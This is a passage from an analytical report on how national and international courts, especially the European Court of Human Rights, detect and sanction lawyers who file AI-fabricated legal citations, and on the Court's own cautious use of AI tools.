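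Australia has several sets of rules because its federal and state courts write their own. The federal family courts issued a practice direction on 29 May 2026. In it, they tell users to verify AI output, confirm that legal sources exist and adapt the material to Australian law, according to the Federal Circuit and Family Court of Australia's *Practice and procedure update* (2026). The last instruction addresses a common form of misuse, where a chatbot offers a genuine foreign decision, such as an American custody ruling, that has no authority in Australia.

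The family courts also require users to consider children's safety and keep sensitive information out of public AI tools. If a judge asks, users should be able to name the tool they used and explain how they reviewed its output. The courts may disregard material, make costs or other orders, or refer the matter to a regulator. Their announcement does not list striking out as a consequence. In a dispute about where a child should live, striking out a parent's case for a bad citation could deprive the judge of information about the child.

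In its 2024 guidelines, the Supreme Court of Victoria said that parties should ordinarily tell each other what help they had received from AI. It issued new guidance in May 2026, and the County Court of Victoria followed with a practice note. Both drew on principles from the state's law reform commission, according to Hall & Wilcox's *County Court of Victoria issues guidance on the use of AI* (2026). A Melbourne lawyer with one family case and one commercial case may therefore have to follow two AI policies at the same time. Opening and reading every authority is the most important part of complying with either.

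### England and Wales

England and Wales had no practice direction on AI for their civil courts as of early December 2026. Judges rely on lawyers' existing duties and on a judgment of 6 June 2025 covering two cases, *Ayinde* and *Al-Haroun*.

In *Ayinde*, a homeless man challenged a London council's failure to house him. His barrister cited five cases that did not exist. When the council's lawyers asked for copies, his solicitors dismissed the problem as "cosmetic errors". A judge ordered the barrister and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each in wasted costs, which lawyers must pay personally when their improper or negligent conduct caused them.

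*Al-Haroun* was a claim for £89.4 million against a Qatari bank. The claimant's side cited 45 authorities. Eighteen did not exist, and many of the others did not contain the quoted words or support the argument. The claimant had done the legal research himself with AI tools, and his solicitor admitted relying on it without checking and apologised.

The High Court referred lawyers in both cases to their regulators. It treated the barrister with five false cases more severely than the solicitor with 18. She denied using AI to draft the document and gave no credible account of where the cases came from, so the court held that her conduct met the threshold for contempt proceedings. It decided not to start them, partly because she was very junior, and warned that other lawyers should not treat this decision as a precedent. The court found that the solicitor's conduct did not meet the threshold,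 because it had no sufficient basis to conclude that he knew the citations were false.

The court also said that guidance alone was not enough and that the heads of chambers and law firms had to take practical measures. Five months later, the Upper Tribunal referred a barrister to the Bar's regulator in *Munir*, over what Charlotin lists as only one fabricated case and four misrepresented ones.

A formal rule may follow. On 29 October 2026 a working group of the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure, recommended a practice direction that would bring the existing verification duties together and explain the existing sanctions. The group rejected a general duty to declare AI use and a requirement to ask for permission, according to Carolino (2026), *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings*. Lawyers would be responsible for any pleading or written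 argument they put their names to, however they drafted it. Witnesses of fact and experts would have to make declarations, much as in Ireland.

The working group, whose remit did not include people without lawyers, asked the Council to consider them "as a matter of urgency" (Legal Futures, *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"*, 2026). They make up most of Lee's entries, so the proposed direction would address the smaller part of the problem first. Rose's *Birss eyes page limit for litigants in person to state their case* (2026) reports that Sir Colin Birss, who chaired the group, has separately suggested a strict page limit for people who set out their own claims. Judges could check shorter documents much faster, though a limit would not make the citations in them accurate.

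### United States federal courts

American federal courts could already punish false citations under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Under this rule, a lawyer who signs a document certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports her legal claims. A New York judge applied the rule in *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023 and imposed a $5,000 penalty. Individual judges and district courts have since added their own requirements, such as certificates about AI use, but there is no uniform federal AI rule. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court based in New Orleans, considered a certification rule but rejected it.

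Some state courts have gone further. Florida has amended its court rules so that filers must verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited", according to the UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). With that wording, courts don't have to decide which software counts as AI.

One of the more severe American penalties of 2026 came in *Lnu v. Blanche*. On 3 June the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, fined the lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. It also made their firm certify its filings for two years. The lawyers had filed a motion to correct their errors without revealing that AI had caused them. The court wrote that lesser sanctions might have been enough if they had disclosed this in the motion and apologised, according to Vaquill. It advised others to alert the court and the opponent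 immediately and disclose the source of the error.

A six-month suspension is a quarter as long as the Romanian lawyer's two-year ban from the European Court of Human Rights. But a lawyer suspended from a busy appeals court for six months may lose more work than one barred from Strasbourg for two years.

The Fifth Circuit reasoned similarly in *Fletcher v. Experian* in February 2026. It ordered counsel to pay $2,500 and said it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. Deleting invented cases isn't enough to correct a filing either. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case, the lawyers deleted them from a document but left in the statements of law that depended on them, and the judge called this a coverup. The resulting penalties and fees totaled $110,204.38, the largest sum among the US lawyer entries.

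Other judges have removed lawyers from cases. In June 2026 a judge removed lawyers on both sides of a case after finding that both sides had used AI in their arguments (Amir, 2026, *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI*). A federal judge in Massachusetts barred a Californian lawyer from an insurance case over false citations in three filings and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of his opponents' costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.

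### Civil-law courts

In most of continental Europe, judges work mainly from legal codes, and appeal courts' rulings guide later judges but do not formally bind them as they do in England. False citations still waste time and can mislead, and several of these courts have had to respond to them.

In September 2024, Spain's Constitutional Court formally warned a lawyer who had filed a complaint with 19 false quotations that he presented as the court's own words. He blamed a badly configured database, but the court held that he was responsible for checking the text wherever it came from. It also informed the Barcelona bar, but did not fine him, although it could have. Like the Strasbourg Chamber, the court treated the source of the error as irrelevant, but its penalty was far lighter.

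Italian judges can make a party pay for abusive litigation under Article 96 of the Code of Civil Procedure. In March 2025 a court in Florence refused to do so in a trade mark dispute in which a lawyer's colleague had taken non-existent rulings from ChatGPT. The judges saw no proof of harm or bad faith, since the false rulings only reinforced a defence that the party had already put forward. Six months later a court in Turin applied the article to an AI-assisted filing, which it described as a heap of abstract and largely irrelevant citations. It ordered the claimant to pay €500 to each opponent and €500 to a public fund, although the claimant, as the lawyer's client, had presumably not chosen the citations. The decision is a rare case of a court punishing misused citations without finding that anyone had invented a case.

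In July 2025, a family judge in Cologne found invented references in a lawyer's submission. The judge listed them in his decision, said that the lawyer had breached his professional duties and told him not to do it again, but imposed no fine. In Germany, the bar and its own courts are mainly responsible for professional discipline, so a trial judge may be able to do little more than criticize a lawyer publicly.

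Romania has no well-known judgment on AI-invented citations, although a local court may have ruled on them without attracting attention. Its judges can fine a party who brings a plainly unfounded claim in bad faith, but that power may not cover a lawyer who carelessly trusted a chatbot. A judge who found false citations might therefore do better to inform the bar, which could discipline the lawyer for negligence.

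### Which sanctions courts use

The available sanctions differ mainly in who pays for the mistake.

| Sanction | Who bears it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Warning or public criticism | The lawyer | Spain's Constitutional Court; Cologne |
| Rejection of a document | The client, if good arguments go too | Available in Ireland and Northern Ireland |
| Costs | The client, or the lawyer personally | £2,000 each in *Ayinde* |
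| Fine | Usually the lawyer | $2,500 each in *Lnu* |
| Striking out | The client | Available in Ireland |
| Removal from the case | The lawyer, and the client who must replace her | The Massachusetts insurance case |
| Suspension from one court | The lawyer, and any clients with cases there | Six months in *Lnu* |
| Referral to a regulator | The lawyer | *Ayinde*, *Al-Haroun* and *Munir* |
| Contempt | The person who acted with the necessary intent | Considered but not pursued in *Ayinde* |

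The best figures on how often courts impose these penalties concern American lawyers. Of the 587 US entries that involve a lawyer, Vaquill counts 158 (27%) that record a sum of more than one dollar, with a median of $3,000. The database marks 116 (20%) as involving a professional sanction. At least 313 entries (53%) therefore record neither, so in most recorded cases the lawyer apparently escaped both. These shares are rough because the sums include opponents' legal fees as well as fines, some entries record only an order to explain, and the columns are incomplete.

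Courts often combine sanctions. Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* reports that in August 2026 a Florida appeals court fined a lawyer and referred him to the state bar after finding at least 46 hallucinations in his filings. Combining the two makes sense because a fine deals with the present case and a referral lets the bar review the lawyer's other work. Contempt, which requires intent, is rare by comparison.

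### Whether sanctions deter

Rule 11 limits an American sanction to what is enough to deter the lawyer, and others in a similar position, from repeating the conduct. There is little evidence on how severe a sanction must be to do this.

Penalties and the publicity around *Mata* did not stop the growth in recorded cases. By Vaquill's count, US entries involving a lawyer rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and had already reached 361 for 2026 by 12 October. An analysis published by Social Science Space also found strong growth worldwide from May 2023 to December 2025.

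The rise in entries does not prove that sanctions fail, because growth has slowed while the use of AI has spread. At its pace to mid-October, 2026 would end with about 460 entries, a little more than twice the 2025 figure, while 2025 had nearly fifteen times as many as 2024. If lawyers filed three times as many AI-assisted documents in 2026 and courts recorded twice as many false citations, the rate per document would have fallen by a third. Judges and opponents have also become more suspicious, so they probably catch a larger share. Better software, wider training and fear of punishment could each explain some of the slowdown, but their effects can't be separated using these counts.

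The usual fine is probably too small to make lawyers check their citations by itself. At the checking times assumed earlier, verifying 40 citations takes nine hours and twenty minutes, which costs a lawyer on a fixed fee $2,800 if she values her time at $300 an hour. If every unchecked document contained a false citation, and a court caught one in ten and imposed the median fine of $3,000, skipping the check would cost her $300 on average. The fine would have to rise to $28,000, or the chance of getting caught to about 93%, before a purely selfish lawyer would check. Few lawyers are so cynical, and most would fear public embarrassment or a referral much more than the fine. But the example suggests that catching more errors would do at least as much good as raising the fines.

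Deterrence also works only on people who know they are taking a risk, and some lawyers who filed false citations trusted the tool they used. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, counsel had used a product from Westlaw, one of the main legal publishers, and the Sixth Circuit warned that errors remain possible even with tools from trusted providers. People who represent themselves are even harder to deter, because they have no licence to lose and may never have heard of anyone else's punishment.

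Courts may also be doing more to deter lawyers from handling errors badly than from filing unchecked citations in the first place. In *Ayinde*, *Fletcher* and *Lnu*, the judges based the severity of their response largely on how the lawyers behaved after someone found the errors. A lawyer who reads those judgments learns to confess quickly, which is useful, but she learns less about the penalty she would face if she filed unchecked citations and then apologised.

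A court could test fairly cheaply whether a rule deters false citations. Each year it could check every citation in a random sample of 1,000 filings and publish the share of filings with at least one fabricated authority. Comparing that share before and after a new rule, and with the share in a similar court without the rule, would show far more about deterrence than counting the lawyers who are caught.

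## How checking citations differs in an international court

Without audits of that kind, a false citation comes to light only if someone involved in the case looks it up. The lawyer who wrote the document can check it before filing, and afterwards her opponent, the court's own lawyers, the judges and sometimes a higher court can. In a national court the opponent usually has the best chance of finding it, while in Strasbourg the Registry does.

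### One invented case in two courts

Suppose the journalist fined for publishing a leaked document appeals in her own country. Her lawyer relies on *Delorme-Vasseur v. France*, no. 97412/16, § 58, the invented judgment from the earlier example. A one-minute search in HUDOC would show that the judgment doesn't exist, but the lawyer trusts her chatbot and files the appeal without checking.

The prosecutor reads the defence lawyer's argument before the hearing and wants to defeat it, so he has good reason to look up a judgment that seems to decide the case. The council's lawyers in *Ayinde* did this and asked for copies of five cases that did not exist. In Qatar, an employee without a lawyer discovered overnight that a cited case was invented.

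If the prosecutor misses a fabricated citation, the judge may catch it. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a US judge who found fabricated quotations in a brief. The lawyer then admitted that he had written the brief with the chatbot Claude. At a hearing, a judge can ask the lawyer to turn to the cited paragraph. But a national judge who hears many kinds of cases may not find an unfamiliar Strasbourg judgment suspicious.

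A higher court may also reject such work. Austria's Supreme Court rejected the first AI-generated appeal it received because the appeal contained hallucinations and fabricated citations and so did not meet the basic standards of legal argument, according to the Austrian lawyer Hanschitz. The prosecutor would probably catch *Delorme-Vasseur*, and if not, it would still face at least one more set of judges.

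If the invented case first appears in the journalist's observations in Strasbourg, the Government has already filed its own. Under the European Court of Human Rights' Rules, it can comment on her claim for compensation, but it can make further legal arguments only if the Chamber or the President of the Section invites them. A government lawyer who spots the fabrication can still write to the Registry, but he has less reason to check the citations when nobody has asked for a reply. The applicant's lawyer is better placed to catch an invented case in the Government's observations because she has to answer them.

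The Registry lawyer who works on the draft judgment is most likely to catch *Delorme-Vasseur*, because he uses the Court's case-law every day and has to open the case to decide whether the draft should discuss it. If he misses it, the Judge Rapporteur and the other six judges know the same case-law and may notice. The European Court of Human Rights said the Chamber discovered the Romanian lawyer's errors, but did not disclose whether a judge, a Registry lawyer or the Government noticed them first.

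Long after a lawyer files observations, it may still be the case that no one has read them closely. The Court takes 28 months on average to examine its more important cases, down from 64, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *‘Impact’ strategy cutting ECtHR’s backlog* (2026). A lawyer who finds her own mistake will therefore often have time to correct it before the judges deliberate.

### What makes checking easier in Strasbourg

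Most of the case-law cited in pleadings before the European Court of Human Rights is the Court's own, which it publishes free on HUDOC. An English judge may receive citations to several levels of English court, to foreign judgments and to law reports behind a paywall. The Strasbourg court also has a permanent legal staff that specialises in its case-law, which few national trial courts have.

The Registry also produces much of the text of routine judgments itself. It has 205 software modules for repetitive cases in which the case-law is settled, such as complaints about prison overcrowding. A Registry lawyer enters the details of the application, and the module calculates the compensation and generates letters, decisions and judgments. An invented case in the pleadings is very unlikely to reach a judgment generated from a template, but it may well go unnoticed because nobody needs to look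 it up. The government is also less likely to catch it, since the Court needs its observations in these cases only if they concern the facts.

The most important cases have the most readers. Seventeen judges sit in the Grand Chamber, and outsiders often intervene. Eleven States, as well as UN bodies and human rights organisations, intervened in three pending cases about migrants at Belarus's borders with Poland, Lithuania and Latvia, according to the Registry's account in the Council of Europe compilation. With that many specialists involved, someone would probably notice an invented judgment on a central point.

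Outsiders can also check citations afterwards. The parties' documents are open to the public unless the President of the Chamber restricts access or they concern settlement talks or highly sensitive material. A researcher could ask for a sample of observations and look up every citation, which would be impossible in most commercial arbitrations.

### Why most filings probably get no full check

The European Court of Human Rights decided 38,573 applications in 2025, according to its *Analysis of statistics 2025* (2026). Single judges decided 27,488 of them, or 71%. The Court delivered 914 judgments, which covered another 7,011 applications because it often joins similar cases.

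The Court's workload has since grown. In the first ten months of 2026 it allocated 33,550 new applications to judges, 22% more than in the same period of 2025, and decided 26,894. The number pending rose to 59,800, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Statistics 1/1-31/10/2026* (2026).

In May 2026 the Registry reported that single judges issued 22,210 inadmissibility decisions in 2024 and that the modules produced 10,412 judgments and decisions. The second figure almost certainly counts applications, since the Court delivered only 1,102 judgments that year. If so, the two figures together cover 32,622 of the 36,819 applications the Court decided, or about 89%.

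The Registry has published no figures on how many citations its staff check, but most filings probably do not get a full check. A single judge can reject a late application without opening any of the judgments it cites. A module does not depend on the parties' citations. The Chamber also treated the time spent verifying the Romanian lawyer's observations as harm to the administration of justice, which suggests that staff do not do this for every document.

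For most applications this is sensible, because a late application is inadmissible whatever its lawyer cites. Lack of time is a weaker explanation in Chamber cases. The Chambers delivered 286 judgments in 2025. If each case involved two sets of observations with 40 citations each, the Registry would have 22,880 citations to check. At the 14 minutes per citation assumed earlier, this would take about 5,340 hours a year, or a little over three lawyers working 1,600 hours each. Confirming only that each case and paragraph exists would take about one lawyer. Joined applications would add to the total, but the Registry could probably manage at least the shorter check.

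Mass filings are less of a problem than their size suggests, because when applicants use the same online template, the Registry needs to find any invented judgment in it only once. Hasan Bakirci, a senior Registry official, described a French campaign against Covid health passes whose website generated nearly 18,000 almost identical applications.

### National law and two official languages

A fabricated national judgment is harder for the Registry to catch. Applicants cite national case-law to show, for example, that a national appeal would have been useless, but HUDOC does not contain the case-law of the 46 States' courts. The respondent Government is the most likely to recognise a false ruling from its own courts, but it normally sees the application only if the case passes the first screening.

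The judge elected in respect of the respondent State always sits in a Chamber and might also recognise a fabricated citation. But a single judge may not examine an application against the State for which he or she was elected, or against his or her State of nationality. This rule protects impartiality, but it excludes the judge who knows that State's law best. A three-judge Committee can also sit without that judge. The Registry's national units partly compensate for this, and the Registry plans eventually to give its lawyers information from national databases through a new case-processing platform.

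Citations are also harder to check when the application and the judgment it cites are in different languages. Until the Government receives notice of the case, an applicant may write in any official language of a Convention State. Except in the Grand Chamber, the Court normally gives each judgment in only one language, English or French. An application in Georgian may therefore quote a French judgment in the lawyer's own translation, and whoever checks the quotation needs to read both languages.

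### If nobody catches it in time

A litigant who loses in a national trial court can often appeal, and the appeal may expose a false citation by her opponent. Like an international court, a national supreme court has no court above it, but other judges have usually examined the arguments before it hears a case.

Decisions by single judges and Committees in Strasbourg are final. A party can ask for a Chamber judgment to be referred to the Grand Chamber, but the case must raise a serious question, and the fact that an invented citation misled the Chamber does not by itself raise one. The panel that considers the request looks only at the existing file and need not explain a refusal.

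The Court can revise a judgment if a party discovers a decisive fact that the Court did not know and the party could not reasonably have known. The discovery that *Delorme-Vasseur* does not exist would be a poor basis for such a request, because it is arguably a point of law rather than fact, and anyone could have searched HUDOC. The Court can also correct obvious mistakes, either on its own initiative or at a party's request made within one month. It could use this power to delete an invented reference, but it could hardly use it to rewrite reasoning that depended on that reference.

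The Court does not publish single-judge decisions on HUDOC, so outsiders have no easy way to find out whether a false citation affected one.

### What each court can do to the lawyer

Neither the Convention nor the Rules of Court gives the Strasbourg Court an express power to fine a lawyer, punish her for contempt or make her pay an opponent's costs. Payments normally go from the State to a successful applicant. When the Court strikes a case out, Rule 43 gives it discretion over costs, which it uses to reimburse applicants. Using the rule to penalise a lawyer would require a very strained reading of it.

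The President of the Chamber may make "any other order" about misleading submissions, which arguably includes a fine. Other international courts have fined lawyers without an express text allowing it. In 2000 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia fined a defence lawyer, Milan Vujin, 15,000 Dutch guilders for contempt, relying on its inherent power. But that was a criminal court, and it was punishing deliberate misconduct. The European Court of Human Rights would be unwise to follow it, because it criticises States for punishing people without a clear legal basis.

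The Strasbourg Court can still affect a lawyer's income indirectly. It orders States to reimburse only costs that were necessary and reasonable, so it could exclude the hours spent on observations full of invented cases from the reimbursement. The client may then have to pay for those hours unless the lawyer waives her fee.

National courts have a wider choice of responses. A Canadian tribunal ordered a lawyer who represented himself to pay CAD 31,150 in costs over AI-fabricated case law, according to Sud.ua's *Canadian Lawyer Fined $31,000 for Fabricated AI Court Precedents*. Ukraine's Supreme Court treats filing unverified AI text as bad-faith conduct that may amount to disrespect to the court, according to the Ukrainian Judiciary website. Charlotin records that an American court referred a lawyer to the Florida Bar for not checking whether three cases supported her claims.

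| Response | National courts | Strasbourg Court | Other international courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs against the lawyer | £2,000 each in *Ayinde* | No express power | UN tribunals and the Caribbean Court award costs against parties |
| Fine | $2,500 each in *Lnu* | No express power | Up to €30,000 at the International Criminal Court |
| Contempt | Available in England | No express power | Yugoslavia tribunal, 2000 |
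| Report to a regulator | *Ayinde*, *Al-Haroun*, *Munir* | Must consult and inform the bar before and after an exclusion | UN Dispute Tribunal in *Kebede* |
| Exclusion | Six months from one court in *Lnu* | All cases, with no maximum period | EU courts, from one case |

The Strasbourg Court has no general procedure for referring lawyers to their regulators. A lawyer's bar still learns of an exclusion because Rule 44D gives it a role in the exclusion procedure. The Rules don't appear to stop the Registry from writing to a bar about less serious errors.

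A 1996 European treaty may complicate any disciplinary action by the bar. It gives people who take part in Strasbourg proceedings immunity from legal process for what they write to the Court, and only the Court can waive that immunity. A bar could argue that discipline is not "legal process", but an accused lawyer might well argue that it is.

The Strasbourg Court can impose mild measures within a single case or a severe one that applies to all cases, with little in between. An English judge can order a lawyer to pay £2,000 for a first offence and let her continue. The Court's President has no such option, which may partly explain why a first known offence led to a two-year exclusion.

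### The Court's own AI

The Registry's ability to catch false citations depends on how its lawyers work, which AI is starting to change. The Registry is testing a chatbot that searches internal documents on procedure, its director of filtering, Klaudiusz Ryngielewicz, says in the Council of Europe compilation. The Registry also uses AI for translation, cybersecurity, video editing and programming. In the planned electronic application form, AI would translate, summarise and classify complaints, and a Registry lawyer would check the result against the file before a judge saw it.

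The Registry's main rule is that AI must assist judges, not replace them. Its guidelines also call for open communication about AI use, regular reviews of performance and risk, and strict data protection. The Court does not allow anyone to store its data outside Europe or use it to train external systems, which is one reason it rejects free AI tools.

The best evidence of how the Registry applies these principles comes from its translators, who have tested specialised software since 2022. They found that it produces first drafts quickly and copes with simple texts, but translates case-law concepts imprecisely or inconsistently, so a qualified translator remains indispensable.

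Veronika Fikfak told the Council of Europe drafting group about a more ambitious plan for a chatbot, "a sort of a ChatGPT for ECHR case law", that would answer legal questions from judges and Registry lawyers and suggest relevant judgments. Ryngielewicz's paper does not describe this chatbot, but it mentions that AI under development for the new case-processing platform will give lawyers information about the case law while they draft.

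Fikfak warns about finality because the Court is a last resort. If AI contributes to a wrong decision, an applicant may lose their last chance of a remedy, and the decision may become a precedent in cases against other States. She argues that even an accurate tool could slow the law's development, because it is trained on past judgments, while the Court adapts the Convention to new problems such as climate change.

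She also points out that a chatbot might present a legal conclusion without the facts that explain it. A Registry lawyer who relied on that answer could apply a real judgment to a case it does not fit. The misused citation would then be in the Court's own draft, which no opponent would see before the judgment came out.

Over-reliance is the more serious problem for citation checking. The usual safeguard is a person who corrects the machine's mistakes, but Fikfak described a habit of blindly following algorithms that weakens this safeguard. She adds that people may treat the machine as a "moral buffer" that reduces their own responsibility, and that depending on it can weaken their critical thinking over time. If Registry lawyers began asking a chatbot about *Delorme-Vasseur* instead of looking it up in HUDOC, the best check in the Strasbourg system would become less reliable.

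The Registry responds that its tools speed up the work without replacing legal analysis, and that judges remain closely involved in every AI project. This addresses who makes the decision, but not Fikfak's point that the person in charge may supervise badly. A rule that a lawyer must check the output works only if the lawyer checks properly, as the Romanian case showed. Fikfak's proposal to test how staff use a tool before introducing it is the better response, and the Registry could include invented cases in those tests.

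Fikfak also wants the Court to publish a human rights impact assessment and tell applicants whether it used AI in their case. The Registry's commitment to openness does not clearly go that far. The Court should be open about its own use of AI, since it expects lawyers to account for theirs. Fikfak warns that flawed AI-assisted decisions could strengthen calls for a right to challenge such decisions or to opt out of AI, and that either right would take up more of an overstretched court's time. She sees this as a reason to introduce the tools slowly and openly.

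### The Council of Europe's work on AI in courts

The drafting group that heard Fikfak is examining the Court's use of new technologies and new trends in litigation. Its work grew out of discussions at a June 2025 conference, whose proceedings appear in the Council of Europe's *The system of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025). The group first met in May 2026 and planned to consider a draft text on the Court's technology in September. It is due to finish by the end of 2027, according to the Council of Europe's *New CDDH-TE Drafting Group begins work on the use of new technologies* (2026). Isabelle Niedlispacher, who was responsible for the draft, was listed at the 2025 conference as the Belgian Government's Agent before the Court, so she knows the system from a litigant's side. The announcement does not commit the group to proposing rules for lawyers' use of AI, although the Romanian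 case gives it a good reason to consider them.

Another Council of Europe body, the European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ), has written guidelines on generative AI for courts. Jan Spoenle, a German judge, presented them to the drafting group. They advise courts to identify a practical need first and then choose the most suitable and least risky technology, which may not be AI. Under the guidelines, courts should know how the parties use generative AI and should not delegate decisions, legal reasoning or the assessment of evidence to it. Judges should also be able to opt out of receiving AI suggestions.

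There is little evidence yet on how well courts' AI tools work. CEPEJ's *2nd Report on the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in the judiciary* (2026) lists 176 digital tools for justice systems, 51 of them added in 2025, but finds that countries do not systematically collect data on the effects of AI. It also criticises projects that pursue technology for its own sake.

### Whether software could screen filings

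Citation screening would meet a clearly defined need, and a program could check without AI whether each cited Strasbourg case and paragraph exists. According to CEPEJ, Spain already has a tool that finds references to legislation in a document and links them to the official gazette.

Such a program would still raise false alarms. A lawyer might mistype a number, or cite a joined case by one of its less familiar numbers. She might also refer to a client's earlier application that was rejected by a single judge; the application is real but does not appear on HUDOC. If the program wrongly flagged 2% of genuine citations, a document with 40 of them would have a 55% chance of at least one false alarm, so a person would have to look at every alert.

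The program would also miss the hardest errors, because it could not tell whether a real paragraph supports the argument. A lawyer might wrongly take a clean result as the Court's approval. A language model could attempt that judgment, but it would make the errors described earlier, and it might flag a new argument merely because no earlier judgment had accepted it. In a court that develops the law, this would penalise some of the most useful submissions. Using a model this way would also come close to delegating legal reasoning, which courts should not delegate under the CEPEJ guidelines.

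A simple citation lookup would work best before filing. When a representative uploads observations to eComms, the platform could show her any citation it cannot match so that she can check it. This would let an honest lawyer correct a mistake before the Registry spends time on it. The same check should apply to governments, which use a separate platform. The Registry already plans to ask bar associations and NGOs to test its electronic application form, and they could test the citation check at the same time.
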